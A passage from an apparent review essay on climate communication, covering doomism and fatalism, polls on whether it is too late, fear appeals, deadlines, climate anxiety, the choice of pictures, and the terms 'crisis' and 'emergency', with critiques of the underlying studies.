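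Mann, Hassol and Toles (2017) made the argument about despair in the Washington Post, writing that "fear does not motivate" and often leads people to disengage, doubt and even dismiss the problem (quoted in Skeptical Science's weekly news roundup, 2017). As a general claim, this conflicts with the meta-analyses of fear appeals, which found that they work on average. Mann's later book, *The New Climate War* (2021), presents doomism as one of several tactics that have replaced outright denial. He argues in an op-ed (summarized by Penn Today) that doom and denial both lead people to disengage, which benefits fossil-fuel companies. The companies may well benefit from despair, but that doesn't show how much of it doomist articles cause.

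### Writers who say catastrophe is coming

Jem Bendell, a British professor of sustainability, went further than Wallace-Wells in his 2018 paper "Deep Adaptation". He considered the collapse of society inevitable, catastrophe probable and human extinction possible, and asked readers to think about how to live with that. The novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in the New Yorker in 2019 that a climate apocalypse is coming and "we need to admit that we can't prevent it".

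Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020), in *Discourses of climate delay*, use Franzen's line as their example of doomism. They list twelve arguments that people who accept climate change use to justify doing little about it, and they class two of them as surrender. One is that politics or human nature will defeat any strong policy ("change is impossible"), and the other, doomism, is that any action is too little, too late. Lamb and colleagues write that doomist statements can leave people in a "paralysing state of shock and resignation". But they acknowledge that they did not measure how these arguments affect behaviour, and that people may make them in good faith. Their list also includes excessive optimism about technology, so they think reassurance can delay action too.

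Franzen fits the category less well than his most famous line suggests, because the same essay supports cutting emissions. His weakest claim is that once the world passes a point of no return, it probably makes no difference in the long run how far warming overshoots two degrees. But if warming rises smoothly with emissions, how far it overshoots matters a great deal.

Defenders of bleak messages have several replies. An article in Common Dreams (2017) suggests that scientists avoid gloomy findings, even when the news is gloomy, partly because they worry about paralysing the public. Bendell, in *The biggest mistakes in climate communications, part 2*, attacks "climate brightsiding" and points out that in the story of the boy who cried wolf, a wolf eventually came. Gottlieb (2024), in *Hope vs Hopium*, asks whose interests it serves to divide people into the hopeful and the doomers. He says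 the hopeful side celebrates market trends and small political victories that fall far short of what is needed, and wants to deny doomers a platform. He has a point that "doomer" can become a way to dismiss anyone who says current policies are failing.

The fullest recent defence is Leisgang and Schwen's *Climate communication is irrationally hopeful* (2026). They write that communicators have told success stories for decades without getting the change they hoped for, and that the campaign to keep warming below 1.5 degrees has failed. They think the belief that bad news discourages people rests on too low a view of human nature, and cite Rebecca Solnit's book about how people help one another after earthquakes and terrorist attacks. They want people to stop asking whether the fight is won or lost and to value preventing every fraction of a degree of warming, even 0.0000001. By the IPCC's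 estimate, preventing that much would take a cut of about 220,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which 110,000 people could achieve in a year by cutting two tonnes each.

So Leisgang and Schwen reject the claim that nothing can help, and Mann could accept much of what they recommend. But they differ from him on motivation. Following the Czech dissident Václav Havel, they think people can act because an action makes sense in itself, whatever its chance of success. Some people clearly do, but Leisgang and Schwen report no experiment on how many, or on whether bleak messages lead more people to act this way. Solnit's neighbours were also responding to a disaster in front of them, with people to dig out of the rubble, while people who hear a forecast have no such immediate task.

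Some of their facts are doubtful. They write that we are in the worst case climate scientists modelled, but current policies are projected to lead to roughly three degrees of warming by 2100, and Colose puts the warming from doing nothing at four to five degrees. They also say the term "nuclear winter" helped create the anti-nuclear movement, but scientists coined it in 1983, when the movement was already decades old.

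### How many people think it is too late

Pollsters have asked about this in several ways. The table gives results from YouGov's *Environment and Climate Change* (2026), from June; George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2025), run with Yale in May; Ipsos' *People and Climate Change* (2026), from January and February; and Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026), from March.

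| Statement | Where and when | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| It is already too late to avoid the worst effects | US, June 2026 | 7% |
| It's already too late to do anything about global warming | US, May 2025 | 16% |
| Climate change is beyond our control, and it's too late to do anything about it | US, early 2026 | 21% |
| The same statement | Average of 31 countries, early 2026 | 25% |
| I will see catastrophic impacts in my lifetime | US, June 2026 | 46% |
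| Countries will not do enough to avoid the worst effects | US, March 2026 | 62% |

Fewer people said it is too late to avoid the worst effects of climate change than said it is too late to do anything about it. This is strange, because anyone who believes the second should also believe the first. The question format probably explains much of the difference. YouGov asked people to choose among several views, while the other polls asked whether they agreed with a single statement, and some people agree with any statement a pollster reads to them. The Ipsos wording may also attract people who think humans never controlled the climate, a view closer to denial than to despair.

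Agreement with the Ipsos statement ranged from 17 percent in Britain and Canada to 62 percent in India. India and Japan were the only countries where more people agreed than disagreed.

Many more people expect catastrophe than think it is too late. In the YouGov poll, at least 39 percent of Americans expected to see catastrophic impacts but did not choose "too late", even assuming that everyone who chose "too late" also expected such impacts. People who doubt that countries will do enough can still want action. Among Democrats, the share who think countries won't do enough rose from 51 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2026, yet Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports from the same poll that 87 percent of Democrats want more climate policy.

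### Whether the belief makes people do less

Comparing fatalists with everyone else could give the wrong answer, because worry can make people both more fatalistic and more active. Suppose that 30 percent of worried people who think there is still time join a campaign, compared with 20 percent of worried people who think it is too late. Among people who aren't worried, the figures are 5 and 3 percent. If 80 percent of fatalists are worried but only 30 percent of other people are, about 17 percent of fatalists join and about 13 percent of the others. Fatalists would look more active, even though they are less active at each level of worry.

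Researchers therefore need to compare people who are equally concerned. Mayer and Smith (2019) came close to this by including how risky people thought climate change was in their analysis of survey data from many countries. People who believed climate change was unstoppable did less about it and were less willing to pay to address it. In the American survey by Marlon and colleagues, fatalistic doubt also predicted less political action, though that measure was about nature being too powerful for humans, not about time running out.

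These results support Mann's view but can't show whether the fatalism or the inaction came first. Someone who doesn't want to give up her car has a motive to believe that giving it up would be pointless. *Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction* (2024) presents a formal model in which voters' beliefs partly serve their own comfort, and the response to climate change depends on the rhetoric voters hear and how much they trust the government. The model shows that inaction could produce convenient beliefs, but not how often it does. If this is the main reason fatalists do less, those argued out of fatalism would find another excuse and do no more than before.

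Events can also make people pessimistic. The rise among Democrats came while the US government was reversing many of its climate policies, and may be a response to those reversals. A campaigner who gives up after losing a vote may then say it is too late, and in a survey she would be counted as someone demobilized by doomism.

Experiments could settle the direction, but few have tested the effect of telling people that it is too late. In an experiment with 1,760 Americans, reading a bleak introduction before a description of the Inflation Reduction Act lowered support for the law among independents. The researchers called the introduction fatalistic, but it did not say that it was too late. It mentioned a mass extinction and said that climate change may soon outpace our ability to adapt. The reported effect was also confined to independents, so it is more likely to be due to chance than if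 all groups had reacted alike.

The doom message in the 63-country project reduced tree planting but made people more willing to share climate information on social media. It too dwelt on how terrible things could become. In three other experiments, texts with pessimistic endings made readers more emotionally aroused, and so more aware of the risk, than texts with optimistic endings. The pessimistic endings still left open the possibility of turning things around.

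Repeated bad news doesn't necessarily make people feel helpless either. Science 2.0's *Climate Doomsday Narratives Are Working, Say Media Academics* (2023) describes a study by Skurka and colleagues in which participants read threatening climate headlines every day for a week. The headlines offered no solutions, yet participants became more confident that they could make a difference. Skurka and colleagues suggest that people may cope with a frightening problem by convincing themselves they have some control over it. This added confidence would help a campaign only if it led to action.

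The closest test of telling people that nothing can help comes from health research, where fear appeals that cast doubt on the remedy still had a small positive effect on average. Those messages were milder than saying that no remedy exists, though, because a vaccine that might fail is still worth having. Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025) registered a large American experiment, *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, that will run until January 2027 and may provide more direct evidence.

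Until then, the main reason not to say "nothing can prevent it" is that it is false, and that is reason enough. The evidence gives writers much less reason to avoid saying that catastrophe is possible, or even likely, as long as they explain what people can still change. Resilience's *We aren't Doomed by Climate Change* (2017), a reply to the Wallace-Wells article, does this in its title, which continues "Right Now we are Choosing to be Doomed."

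The academic commentary *I have no future* recommends explaining to people who already think it is too late that doomism misreads the science, that limiting warming can still save a great deal, and that more people support climate action than we tend to assume. For example, Mann responds to people who think methane has already made extinction-level warming unavoidable by citing evidence about ancient warming and the present (Harvard Gazette, 2024). These replies seem sensible, but they can't do much for someone who uses fatalism as an excuse not to act.

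### "Twelve years" and other deadlines

A deadline adds urgency, but it also seems to imply that after that date it will be too late. The best-known climate deadline comes from the IPCC's October 2018 special report on 1.5 degrees of warming. In the scenarios that kept warming to about 1.5 degrees with little or no overshoot, net carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45 percent from their 2010 level by 2030 and reached zero around 2050. Since 2030 was twelve years away, newspapers and campaigners began saying the world had twelve years left to prevent catastrophe.

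The report described what meeting one target would take. It did not predict that disaster would strike in 2030, or that action after 2030 would be useless. It estimated that the world could emit about 580 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have a 50 percent chance of meeting the target, or 420 billion for a 66 percent chance. At the emission rate of the time, about 42 billion tonnes a year, those amounts would last 14 years and 10 years. The deadline therefore moves by four years depending on how much risk of failure we are willing to accept, so it is not a fixed physical threshold.

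People can misread a deadline in two ways. When it passes, those who expected a disaster on that date may decide that the warning was false, and those who thought it was the last chance may give up. We already have some early experience of this with the 1.5-degree limit. According to Probable Futures' *Director's letter 2026* (2026), the past three years have averaged more than 1.5 degrees of warming. Governments' 1.5-degree goal refers to a longer average, usually taken over about twenty years, but most people probably don't know that.

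Leisgang and Schwen complain that there was no outcry when the world first spent twelve months above the 1.5-degree limit, in early 2024. There is also no sign that large numbers of people gave up. In YouGov polls, 9 percent of Americans thought it was too late to avoid the worst effects in December 2025 and 7 percent in June 2026, a difference well within the margin of error. Neither poll shows what people would have thought if campaigners had never stressed 1.5 degrees, so this is only weak evidence that missed deadlines do little harm.

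A deadline for a specific decision is safer. If a legislature votes on an insulation bill on 12 May, a letter that arrives on 13 May is too late, but nobody will conclude that the planet is doomed. For the climate as a whole, a writer can express urgency as a rate, by saying that every ten years of emissions at today's level adds nearly a fifth of a degree of warming. That sentence will still be true in 2031 if emissions haven't changed.

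### Climate anxiety as a harm and a motive

Bleak messages may also hurt the people who read them, which would count against the messages even if they worked. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Fifty-nine percent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45 percent said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Fifty-six percent agreed that humanity is doomed. That is far more than the share of adults who tell pollsters it is too late, perhaps because people can call humanity doomed to express dread as well as to make a forecast.

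The survey doesn't show that messages caused the distress. Young people in the Philippines, one of the ten countries, may worry because of typhoons. Anxious people may also worry more about everything. *Climate Anxiety Among Undergraduates at an R1 University in the United States* (Watt, 2026) surveyed 547 students, mostly with questions from a global youth survey, and found that climate anxiety rose almost in proportion to general anxiety. Students who came across climate information more often, especially online and in class, were also more anxious about the climate. But anxious students may seek out more of that information, so either could cause the other.

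Watt describes climate anxiety as both a risk to mental health and a possible motive for getting involved. It can be both because the term covers different states, from worrying enough to go to a meeting to being unable to sleep or study. *AI-inferred expressed well-being and collective-action discourse in climate-change campaigns on X* (2026) summarizes research that links climate anxiety to persistent worry and impairment and finds that concern about the climate can coexist with hope and engagement. Other research suggests that helplessness and isolation are associated with less action. Powerlessness was among the most common feelings in Watt's sample, along with frustration and worry.

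Distress often doesn't lead to activism. In the June YouGov poll, 27 percent of Americans said that concern about climate change caused them distress such as anxiety or grief, and 18 percent said they did any climate advocacy. Even if every advocate was distressed, at least a third of the distressed people did no advocacy. Some may be too ill or too busy. Others may never have heard of anything they could join. For them, a bleak article that names a local group and its next meeting is likely to be kinder and more useful than one that gives only the bad news.

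## Which pictures to use

Most climate messages come with a picture, and some people will look at the picture without reading the text. A writer can describe a danger and then say what people can do about it, but a photograph usually shows only one of these. Photographs that make climate change feel important rarely make people feel able to act.

### Importance and efficacy

Critics of frightening pictures often cite *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009), which reports two small studies of how people respond to images and symbols of climate change. The researchers used interviews, focus groups and image-sorting exercises. They concluded that frightening images attract attention but are generally a poor way to motivate personal engagement, and that people engage most with unthreatening images linked to their everyday concerns. The title is stronger than the evidence, because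 the researchers asked how the images made people feel but didn't measure what participants did afterwards.

O'Neill, Boykoff and colleagues (2013), in *On the use of imagery for climate change engagement*, used a more systematic approach called Q methodology. They held workshops in Melbourne, Norwich and Boulder, Colorado, with pictures from Australian, British and American newspapers. Participants arranged the pictures on a grid by how important each one made climate change feel, then again by how able each one made them feel to do something about it. The researchers then looked for patterns shared by many participants' arrangements, and one pattern dominated in all three countries.

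The table shows where the main kinds of picture ranked, according to *Engaging with Climate Change Imagery* (O'Neill, 2017), a review of the field.

| Picture | Makes climate change feel important | Makes people feel able to act |
|---|---|---|
| Flood seen from the air, melting ice sheet, cracked ground | High | Low |
| Deforestation, coral reef | High | Low |
| Polar bear | Fairly high | Not high |
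| Solar panels, wind farm, electric car | Little effect | High |
| Traffic jam | Little effect | High, especially in Britain and Australia |
| Politicians | Low | Low in Australia |

Few pictures, if any, scored high on both. Julia Metag and colleagues later repeated the exercise with 75 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. According to IKMZ, the University of Zurich's communication department, people again linked pictures of impacts with importance, and pictures of renewable energy and transport with self-efficacy. Newspapers mostly printed neither kind. In O'Neill's count of 2011 coverage, 28 percent of the images showed a politician and fewer than 7 percent showed new forms of energy.

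### Why a low score is not a harmful effect

A sorting exercise only compares pictures with one another, so it can't show that pictures of disaster undermine self-efficacy, though people often summarize these results that way. Pictures of a flood, a wind farm and a solar roof might all make a woman feel more able to act than she did before, but she would still have to put one of them last.

Hart and Feldman (2016) ran a more direct test by showing a large panel of Americans mock news stories with various pictures or none. Pictures of a flood, smokestacks and a protest march changed neither how important people thought climate change was nor how able they felt to act. So the flood picture did no detectable harm, but it didn't have the expected benefit either. One photograph in a news story may have too little effect to detect.

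A picture of solar panels made readers feel more able to act than a story without a picture, and that feeling led to stronger intentions to act, according to the University of Michigan's *Images in climate change stories spur readers to action*. O'Neill's review adds that this happened when the text also discussed what people could do. The link between feeling able and intending to act is only a correlation, as it was in Feldman and Hart's earlier test of articles about the EPA.

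Researchers have also tended to treat unpleasant feelings as a sign that people are disengaging. O'Neill's review describes an analysis which argued that pictures of extreme weather would provoke fear and helplessness. The analysts relied on their own interpretation of the pictures and did not experiment on viewers. Even when viewers report feeling overwhelmed, they may still act. In one discussion group, a participant said that a distressing picture made them feel "emotionally abused" and want to get away from it. Someone else saw the same picture and thought about donating, travelling there to help or taking people in.

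### What the largest survey found

Those discussion groups were part of a project by Climate Outreach, a British charity, and its academic partners. Chapman, Corner and colleagues (*Climate visuals*, 2016) held four groups in London and Berlin, with 32 people in total, then surveyed 3,014 people in Britain, Germany and the United States. Each respondent saw six pictures of either causes, impacts or solutions, with the category chosen at random. The table gives the average ratings.

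| Question | Causes | Impacts | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the picture make you feel? (−5 to +5) | −1.68 | −1.14 | +1.21 |
| Does it make you want to change your behaviour? (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.36 | 2.98 |
| Does it make you more supportive of climate policy? (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.84 | 4.36 |

Pictures of solutions made people feel best but motivated them least. Pictures of climate impacts were more motivating than pictures of solutions by about d = 0.4 on both behaviour and policy. Among people who saw impacts, those less sceptical about climate change felt worse and also wanted to do more, which is evidence against the idea that upset viewers disengage.

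This doesn't show that pictures of solutions are a bad choice, because two of the six pictures in the "solutions" set were of a politician and a protester with his face painted blue, and both did badly. If those two averaged, say, 2.5 on wanting to change behaviour, the other four must have averaged about 3.2, much closer to the figure for impacts. Of the 24 pictures in the survey, children celebrating their school's solar panels came sixth on this question and a solar roof came ninth, just ahead of a flooded British town.

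The survey also asked people whether a picture motivated them, and people are often poor judges of what influences them. Everyone saw pictures, so the results show only how the pictures compare with one another.

### The Climate Visuals principles

Corner, Webster and colleagues, in *Climate Visuals*, turned the results into seven principles for communicators:

- Show real people, not staged photographs.
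- Tell new stories instead of repeating familiar images.
- Show the causes of climate change on a large scale.
- Remember that impacts are emotionally powerful, and pair them with an action people can take.
- Show impacts that are local but serious.
- Be very careful with pictures of protest.
- Understand the audience.

The evidence for these recommendations varies, but both the groups and the survey support the advice on scale. People in the groups resisted the idea that a family standing by its car had anything to do with climate change, and one said driving is simply normal. A congested motorway did better in the survey, perhaps because it doesn't blame any one driver.

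The case for authenticity comes mostly from the groups, and the survey partly contradicts it. Group members mocked a picture of a smiling family watching a man fit draught excluders, and they called a picture of children with solar panels "staged". They preferred a man laying roof insulation because he seemed to be doing real work. But in the survey, the picture of the children produced the most positive feelings of any, and it ranked 12 places above the man with the insulation for making people want to change their behaviour. Solar panels may just be more appealing than insulation. Or people may enjoy criticizing a posed photograph when asked to discuss it, but respond well to it in a leaflet.

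Pictures of local impacts also divided the groups. Some people found a flood in their own country more worrying because they could imagine it happening to them, which suggests that it made them feel more susceptible. Others thought a British flood victim would be fine because he would have insurance. In the survey, local floods scored well, with the German flood rated highest, then the American, then the British. But Germans rated pictures of all kinds higher than Americans did, and Americans rated them higher than the British did, so this order may have nothing to do with the floods.

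### Polar bears, protesters and beaches

The polar bear is the best-known symbol of climate change, and researchers have often advised against using it. Yet it scored highest of the survey's 24 pictures for making people want to change their behaviour. People in the discussion groups were much less enthusiastic. Several were tired of seeing it, and one who felt sorry for the bears said, "I might donate for the polar bear thingy, but not for global warming."

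Both results can be true, because the survey measured quick reactions while the groups gave people time to think about how often they had seen a picture before. In the survey, people who understood a picture immediately tended to rate it highly on everything else. *Beyond polar bears* also cites Kate Manzo's finding that a lone bear is very good at provoking pity and charitable giving but appeals mainly to people who already love wildlife. A bear therefore suits a wildlife charity's appeal but is riskier for a campaign about home insulation.

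The evidence against protest pictures is weaker than the advice suggests. The survey tested only one picture of a protester, the man with the blue face, and it ranked 21st of 24. It motivated people who accepted climate science no more than it motivated sceptics. The groups saw a wider range of protest pictures and were cynical about most of them, though they responded better to protesters whom climate change had directly harmed. In Hart and Feldman's experiment, a picture of a march made no difference to readers. None of this shows how such pictures affect the small minority who might join a protest, and an organiser may care far more about those people than about the average viewer.

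The usual pictures of heatwaves have the opposite problem of being too cheerful. News outlets often show people swimming or enjoying the sun, according to IKMZ's *Carbonbrief*, which summarizes a guest post by O'Neill. A
picture of children playing in a fountain above a story about heat deaths gives readers conflicting messages about how severe the danger is. It seems sensible to choose a picture that matches the story, such as a patient being treated for heatstroke, but the reason is accuracy more than any measured effect on readers.

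Very dramatic images can also weaken a warning. O'Neill's review describes a 2006 study of people who watched *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film in which the planet abruptly enters an ice age. They became more concerned about climate change but thought it was less likely to cause extreme events. The film seems to have raised perceived severity and lowered perceived susceptibility.

### What people do after seeing a picture

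Research on climate pictures has grown quickly, but little of it tests how they affect behaviour. *Visualizing climate change in the media* (Bravo, Walter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 124 publications from 2005 to 2024, more than half of them from the last five years. Of the 178 uses of a research method it counted, 73 were manual content analyses, which describe what the media show, and only three were experiments. Its search covered research on pictures in the media, so it will have missed some psychology experiments. Most of the research concerned Western countries. A 2026 meta-analysis addresses the separate question of whether pictures persuade better than text.

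The best evidence on real behaviour comes from the megastudy by Goldwert and colleagues, in which a threatening exercise with pictures and text increased both donations and letters. The text offered a remedy, so frightening pictures need not stop people from acting when they are paired with one.

By contrast, frightening video clips made adolescents in the other experiment report doing less to cut emissions. The two experiments differed in their participants' ages, material and outcomes, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. Video may be more upsetting than photographs, and teenagers have fewer ways to act than adults.

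The effect of a picture may also depend on the viewer's politics. Feldman and Hart (2018) tested news pictures and texts on a national sample and found that pictures of climate action made people across the political spectrum more hopeful. Texts about action also reduced fear and anger. Both hope and fear were linked to more support for climate policies, though the influence of emotions depended on ideology.

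### Choosing among three pictures

Suppose a residents' group wants people who already worry about climate change to come to a meeting about buying solar panels together. Its leaflet has room for one photograph, which could show a flooded street, a starving polar bear or neighbours fitting panels to a roof.

The picture of the neighbours is the best choice because these readers already think the problem is important but may doubt that they can do anything about it. Both sorting studies linked pictures of solar panels with feeling able to act, and Hart and Feldman's experiment found the same effect when it compared a picture of panels with no picture. The evidence on self-efficacy is therefore fairly firm. The evidence that the picture would bring more people to a meeting is weak, because none of these studies measured attendance.

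The picture of the flooded street would probably do no harm. Flood pictures did well in the survey, and Hart and Feldman found no sign that such pictures made people feel less able to act. But this one mostly shows these readers something they already believe, and it has no obvious connection to a meeting about solar panels. If the leaflet had room for two pictures, the flood could go beside the neighbours to show why the panels matter. Chapman and colleagues recommend this kind of pairing, though they did not test it against either picture alone.

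The starving bear is the weakest choice for this purpose. It would attract attention, and the polar bear's first place in the survey counts in its favour, but that picture showed a bear on melting ice, not a starving one. The discussion groups also suggest that some people would sympathise with the bear but not with the campaign. And a single animal may be starving for reasons unrelated to the climate. In 2018, National Geographic admitted that it had gone too far in linking climate change to a starving bear in a widely watched video.

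The group should photograph the neighbours at work rather than posing, since this costs nothing and avoids the ridicule that staged pictures attracted. Chapman and colleagues suggest that pictures of other people taking action may have motivated viewers less because they implied that someone else was already dealing with the problem. A caption could prevent that impression by giving the reader something to do: "Nine households on Alder Street fitted these panels together last spring. Help us plan the next street at the library on 14 May."

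If the group instead wanted to interest residents who had never thought much about climate change, the flooded street would be the better choice, especially if they knew the street. The evidence for this is less firm. The sorting studies and the survey support it, but in Hart and Feldman's experiment, a picture of a flood did not make climate change seem any more important.

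## Whether to say "change", "crisis" or "emergency"

Many campaigners think "climate change" sounds too mild to move anyone, and want people to say "climate crisis" or "climate emergency" instead. Switching terms would be a very simple way to make a message more alarming. The effect is also easy to test, because researchers can change one word and leave the rest of the message alone.

### How the words spread

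In the early 2000s the dispute was over whether to say "global warming" or "climate change". Frank Luntz, an adviser to the George W. Bush administration, preferred "climate change" because it sounded less frightening. The IPCC has had "climate change" in its name since 1988, although Young (2025), in *Calling it the ‘climate crisis’ doesn’t spur more action*, writes that a Bush adviser coined the term in 2002.

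"Crisis" became more common in 2006, when Al Gore released the film *An Inconvenient Truth*, and again after 2017. *Transformative Frames for Climate Threat in the Anthropocene* defines a crisis as an urgent threat to a community's structures and values, and notes that "emergency" adds immediate danger. A government can also declare an emergency.

In May 2016, Australian campaigners launched a petition asking parliaments and councils to declare a climate emergency. Darebin, a city in the Melbourne area, became the first to do so that December, and 413 local governments had followed by 22 March 2019, according to The Climate Mobilization's *The exponential growth of local Climate Emergency declarations* (2019). The UK House of Commons passed a non-binding motion declaring one on 1 May 2019, soon after protests by Extinction Rebellion. New Statesman (2021) credits the group with popularising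 the phrase. Later that month, the Guardian told its journalists to prefer "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" because its editor thought "climate change" sounded "rather passive and gentle". In November, more than 11,000 scientists signed a warning that the planet faces a climate emergency.

The campaign website Climate Emergency Declaration counts 2,366 jurisdictions in 40 countries that have declared a climate emergency. Together, these jurisdictions have more than a billion inhabitants. Growth has slowed (Quartz reported 2,248 declarations in 2022), and some councils have withdrawn theirs. Coffs Harbour in Australia withdrew its 2022 declaration in September 2026 (Mahony, 2026, *Coffs Harbour council rescinds climate emergency declaration*). *Reform council proposes scrapping climate emergency declaration* (Barber, 2026) lists four British councils run by the right-wing party Reform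 UK that have also withdrawn their declarations.

"Crisis" and "emergency" also spread quickly in the media. By one estimate that Grist cites, "climate crisis" was 20 times as common in 2021 as in 2018, and "climate emergency" 76 times. "Climate change" remained the usual term even in paid campaigning. *Sponsored messaging about climate change on Facebook* (2022) found "climate change" in 175,808 posts in the United States, Britain and Canada, "climate crisis" in 32,892 and "climate emergency" in 11,648.

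Over roughly the same years, the share of people who said they cared little or not at all about climate change rose from 22 percent in 2018 to 27 percent in 2023, according to *Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction*. Too much else happened in that time, including a pandemic, to attribute the rise to the change in wording, so experiments are a better guide to its effect.

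### Changing only the word

Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, showed more than 2,300 people mock Twitter news posts that used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". The posts described impacts such as wildfires, actions such as state climate plans, or both. The choice of term had no effect on readers' emotions, their support for climate policy or their belief that action could help. If each term had a third of the participants, the experiment could reliably detect effects as small as about d = 0.14, so any benefit it missed was probably small.

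The topic of the posts mattered more. Compared with posts about actions, posts about impacts made readers more afraid, less hopeful and less confident that action would help, according to Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021).

Readers found news that said "climate emergency" slightly less credible and less newsworthy than news that said "climate change". The phrase may sound alarmist, as Grist suggests. Editors needn't worry much about this difference unless other researchers repeat the result, but "climate emergency" didn't increase engagement either.

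Reading a few short posts may also not show the effect of reading about an emergency for years. Feldman and Hart say that long exposure could build support for action or lead some people to disengage, but they did not test either possibility. The terms may also have become so common by 2020, when they ran the experiment, that readers no longer noticed them.

*Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra, 2024) reports a national survey of 5,137 Americans, each of whom answered questions that used one of five terms. According to Grist, about 70 percent said they were concerned about "climate change" or "global warming", 65 percent about the "climate crisis" or "climate emergency", and 48 percent about "climate justice". "Crisis" and "emergency" did not make the problem seem more urgent either. The term made little difference to people's willingness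 to support climate policies or eat less red meat, though willingness was again lowest for "climate justice".

By Lehr's rule, detecting a difference between 70 and 65 percent takes about 1,400 people per group. There were only about 1,000 people per term, but combining the two familiar terms and the two dramatic ones makes two groups of about 2,000, so the gap between familiar and dramatic terms is probably real.

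Bruine de Bruin and colleagues explain the result by familiarity. While 88 percent of respondents knew the term "climate change", only 33 percent knew "climate justice", and people can't easily say they are concerned about something they have never heard of. If that is the reason, the result applies better to survey questions and slogans than to articles, where a reader who sees "the climate crisis" beside a photograph of a flood will know what it means. The gap should also shrink as the terms become better known, although the researchers warn in their summary for The Conversation, *If You Want Americans to Pay Attention to Climate Change* (2024), that familiarity might not make the terms more effective.

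The USC Price School article *Just say “climate change”*, published by the lead researcher's university, concludes that the gentler wording is more effective. That conclusion is too strong, because the wording made a difference of only five points in concern and almost none in what people were willing to do. Concern varied far more by party than by label, with 91 percent of Democrats concerned about "climate change", compared with 37 percent of Republicans.

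Other large tests also found little effect. *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (2024) describes two experiments with 6,132 people, one in 63 countries and one in the United States. They compared ten terms, including "global boiling" and "carbon pollution", and found no difference in people's willingness to act. Even the older choice between "climate change" and "global warming" may not matter. Soutter and Mõttus asked 5,717 people in the United States, Britain and Australia whether one or the other was happening, and 88.8 percent accepted "climate change" while 88.0 percent accepted "global warming", according to The Psychologist. An earlier American experiment about half that size had found a difference.

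### Whether "crisis" backfires with some people

The claim that "crisis" puts some people off rests largely on a survey in Taiwan. Hung and Bayrak (2020), in *Comparing the effects of climate change labelling*, telephoned 1,892 people in November 2019 and asked half of them about "climate change" and half about the "climate crisis". Both groups gave similar answers to all 13 questions, but Hung and Bayrak found what they call backlash effects in some subgroups. People who believed in social hierarchy, for example, had slightly less faith in collective action when asked about the "climate crisis" (4.18 against 4.33 on the answer scale).

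These subgroup results are weak evidence. Hung and Bayrak divided the sample into ten overlapping subgroups by sex, age, education and worldview, and compared the two labels on 13 questions in each, 130 comparisons in all. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce six or seven significant differences, and they found eight. Two of the eight favoured "crisis": women were more willing to reduce their own impact, and fatalists were more worried. The most striking difference, in how often individualists discussed the subject with their families, was based on 56 people.

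Hung and Bayrak also cite a pilot study of American college students in which, of four terms, "climate disruption" produced the most concern and "climate crisis" the least. Feldman and Hart did not find a similar pattern in a much larger sample.

Writers can convey urgency with facts, as in this invented example: "Oakfield's schools closed for heat on nine days last June, and the council has set aside no money to cool them." Readers would learn from it what the danger is, whom it affects and who could act, none of which they would learn from "Oakfield faces a climate emergency".

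### Telling people that scientists call it a crisis

A communicator can also report that experts use the word "crisis". *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 10,527 people. One group read the classic consensus message, that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group read the same message plus a sentence saying that 88 percent of climate scientists agree that climate change constitutes a crisis. The control group read that 97 percent of dentists recommend brushing twice a day.

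The table gives each message's effect compared with the control group.

| Outcome | Classic message (d) | Message with "crisis" added (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists accept human-caused climate change | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Belief that it is a crisis | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Worry | 0.05 | 0.04 |
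| Support for public action | 0.02 | 0.02 |

People who read the extra sentence gave higher estimates of how many scientists see a crisis than the control group did (d = 0.23), and were more confident in those estimates than people who read only the classic message (d = 0.44). But they were no more likely to believe in the crisis themselves, and no more worried or supportive of action. For those three outcomes, the interval for the difference between the two messages never rises above 0.05, so any benefit was tiny.

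Većkalov and colleagues suggest two reasons. Before reading anything, participants underestimated the 97 percent figure by 12 points on average but the 88 percent figure by only 4, so the second sentence added little to what they already believed. Placing 88 percent beside 97 may also draw attention to the scientists who disagree.

The sample may also have left little room for improvement. The researchers recruited mostly unpaid volunteers, largely through social media and mailing lists, and 68 percent had a university degree. The sentence might do more for people who think that scientists are divided about how serious the problem is. The researchers found no sign that it antagonised sceptical audiences. People on the right and people with less trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others, mainly because their first guesses were further off.

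Anyone who borrows the sentence should correct it. The 88 percent comes from a survey of IPCC authors, not of climate scientists in general.

### The political argument over "emergency"

Many supporters of the word "emergency" care more about what governments feel entitled to do than about readers' opinions. The 2016 Australian petition argued that wartime mobilisations had proved how quickly nations can restructure their economies under an extreme threat, and Canadian campaigners have made the same argument from their country's effort in the Second World War. These supporters think that declaring an emergency gives officials a reason to bring forward targets, spend more and seek new legal powers. The Climate Mobilization, an American campaign group, reports that some local governments have done these things after declaring one.

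Legal Planet's *A Crisis in Climate Communications* (2025) defends strong terms by arguing that precision matters in journalism, policy and law, whether or not a term persuades anyone. This is a good reply to the experiments, because accuracy alone can justify using a word. The argument supports "crisis" better than "emergency", though, because the survey of IPCC authors covered only "crisis".

Some critics fear rule by exception, in which a government uses an emergency to suspend ordinary rights and debate. In 2015, for example, French police used a state of emergency declared after terrorist attacks to put two dozen climate activists under house arrest during the Paris climate talks. Hung and Bayrak mention related objections, including that the word "emergency" makes climate change seem a matter for governments instead of the public and pushes other social concerns aside.

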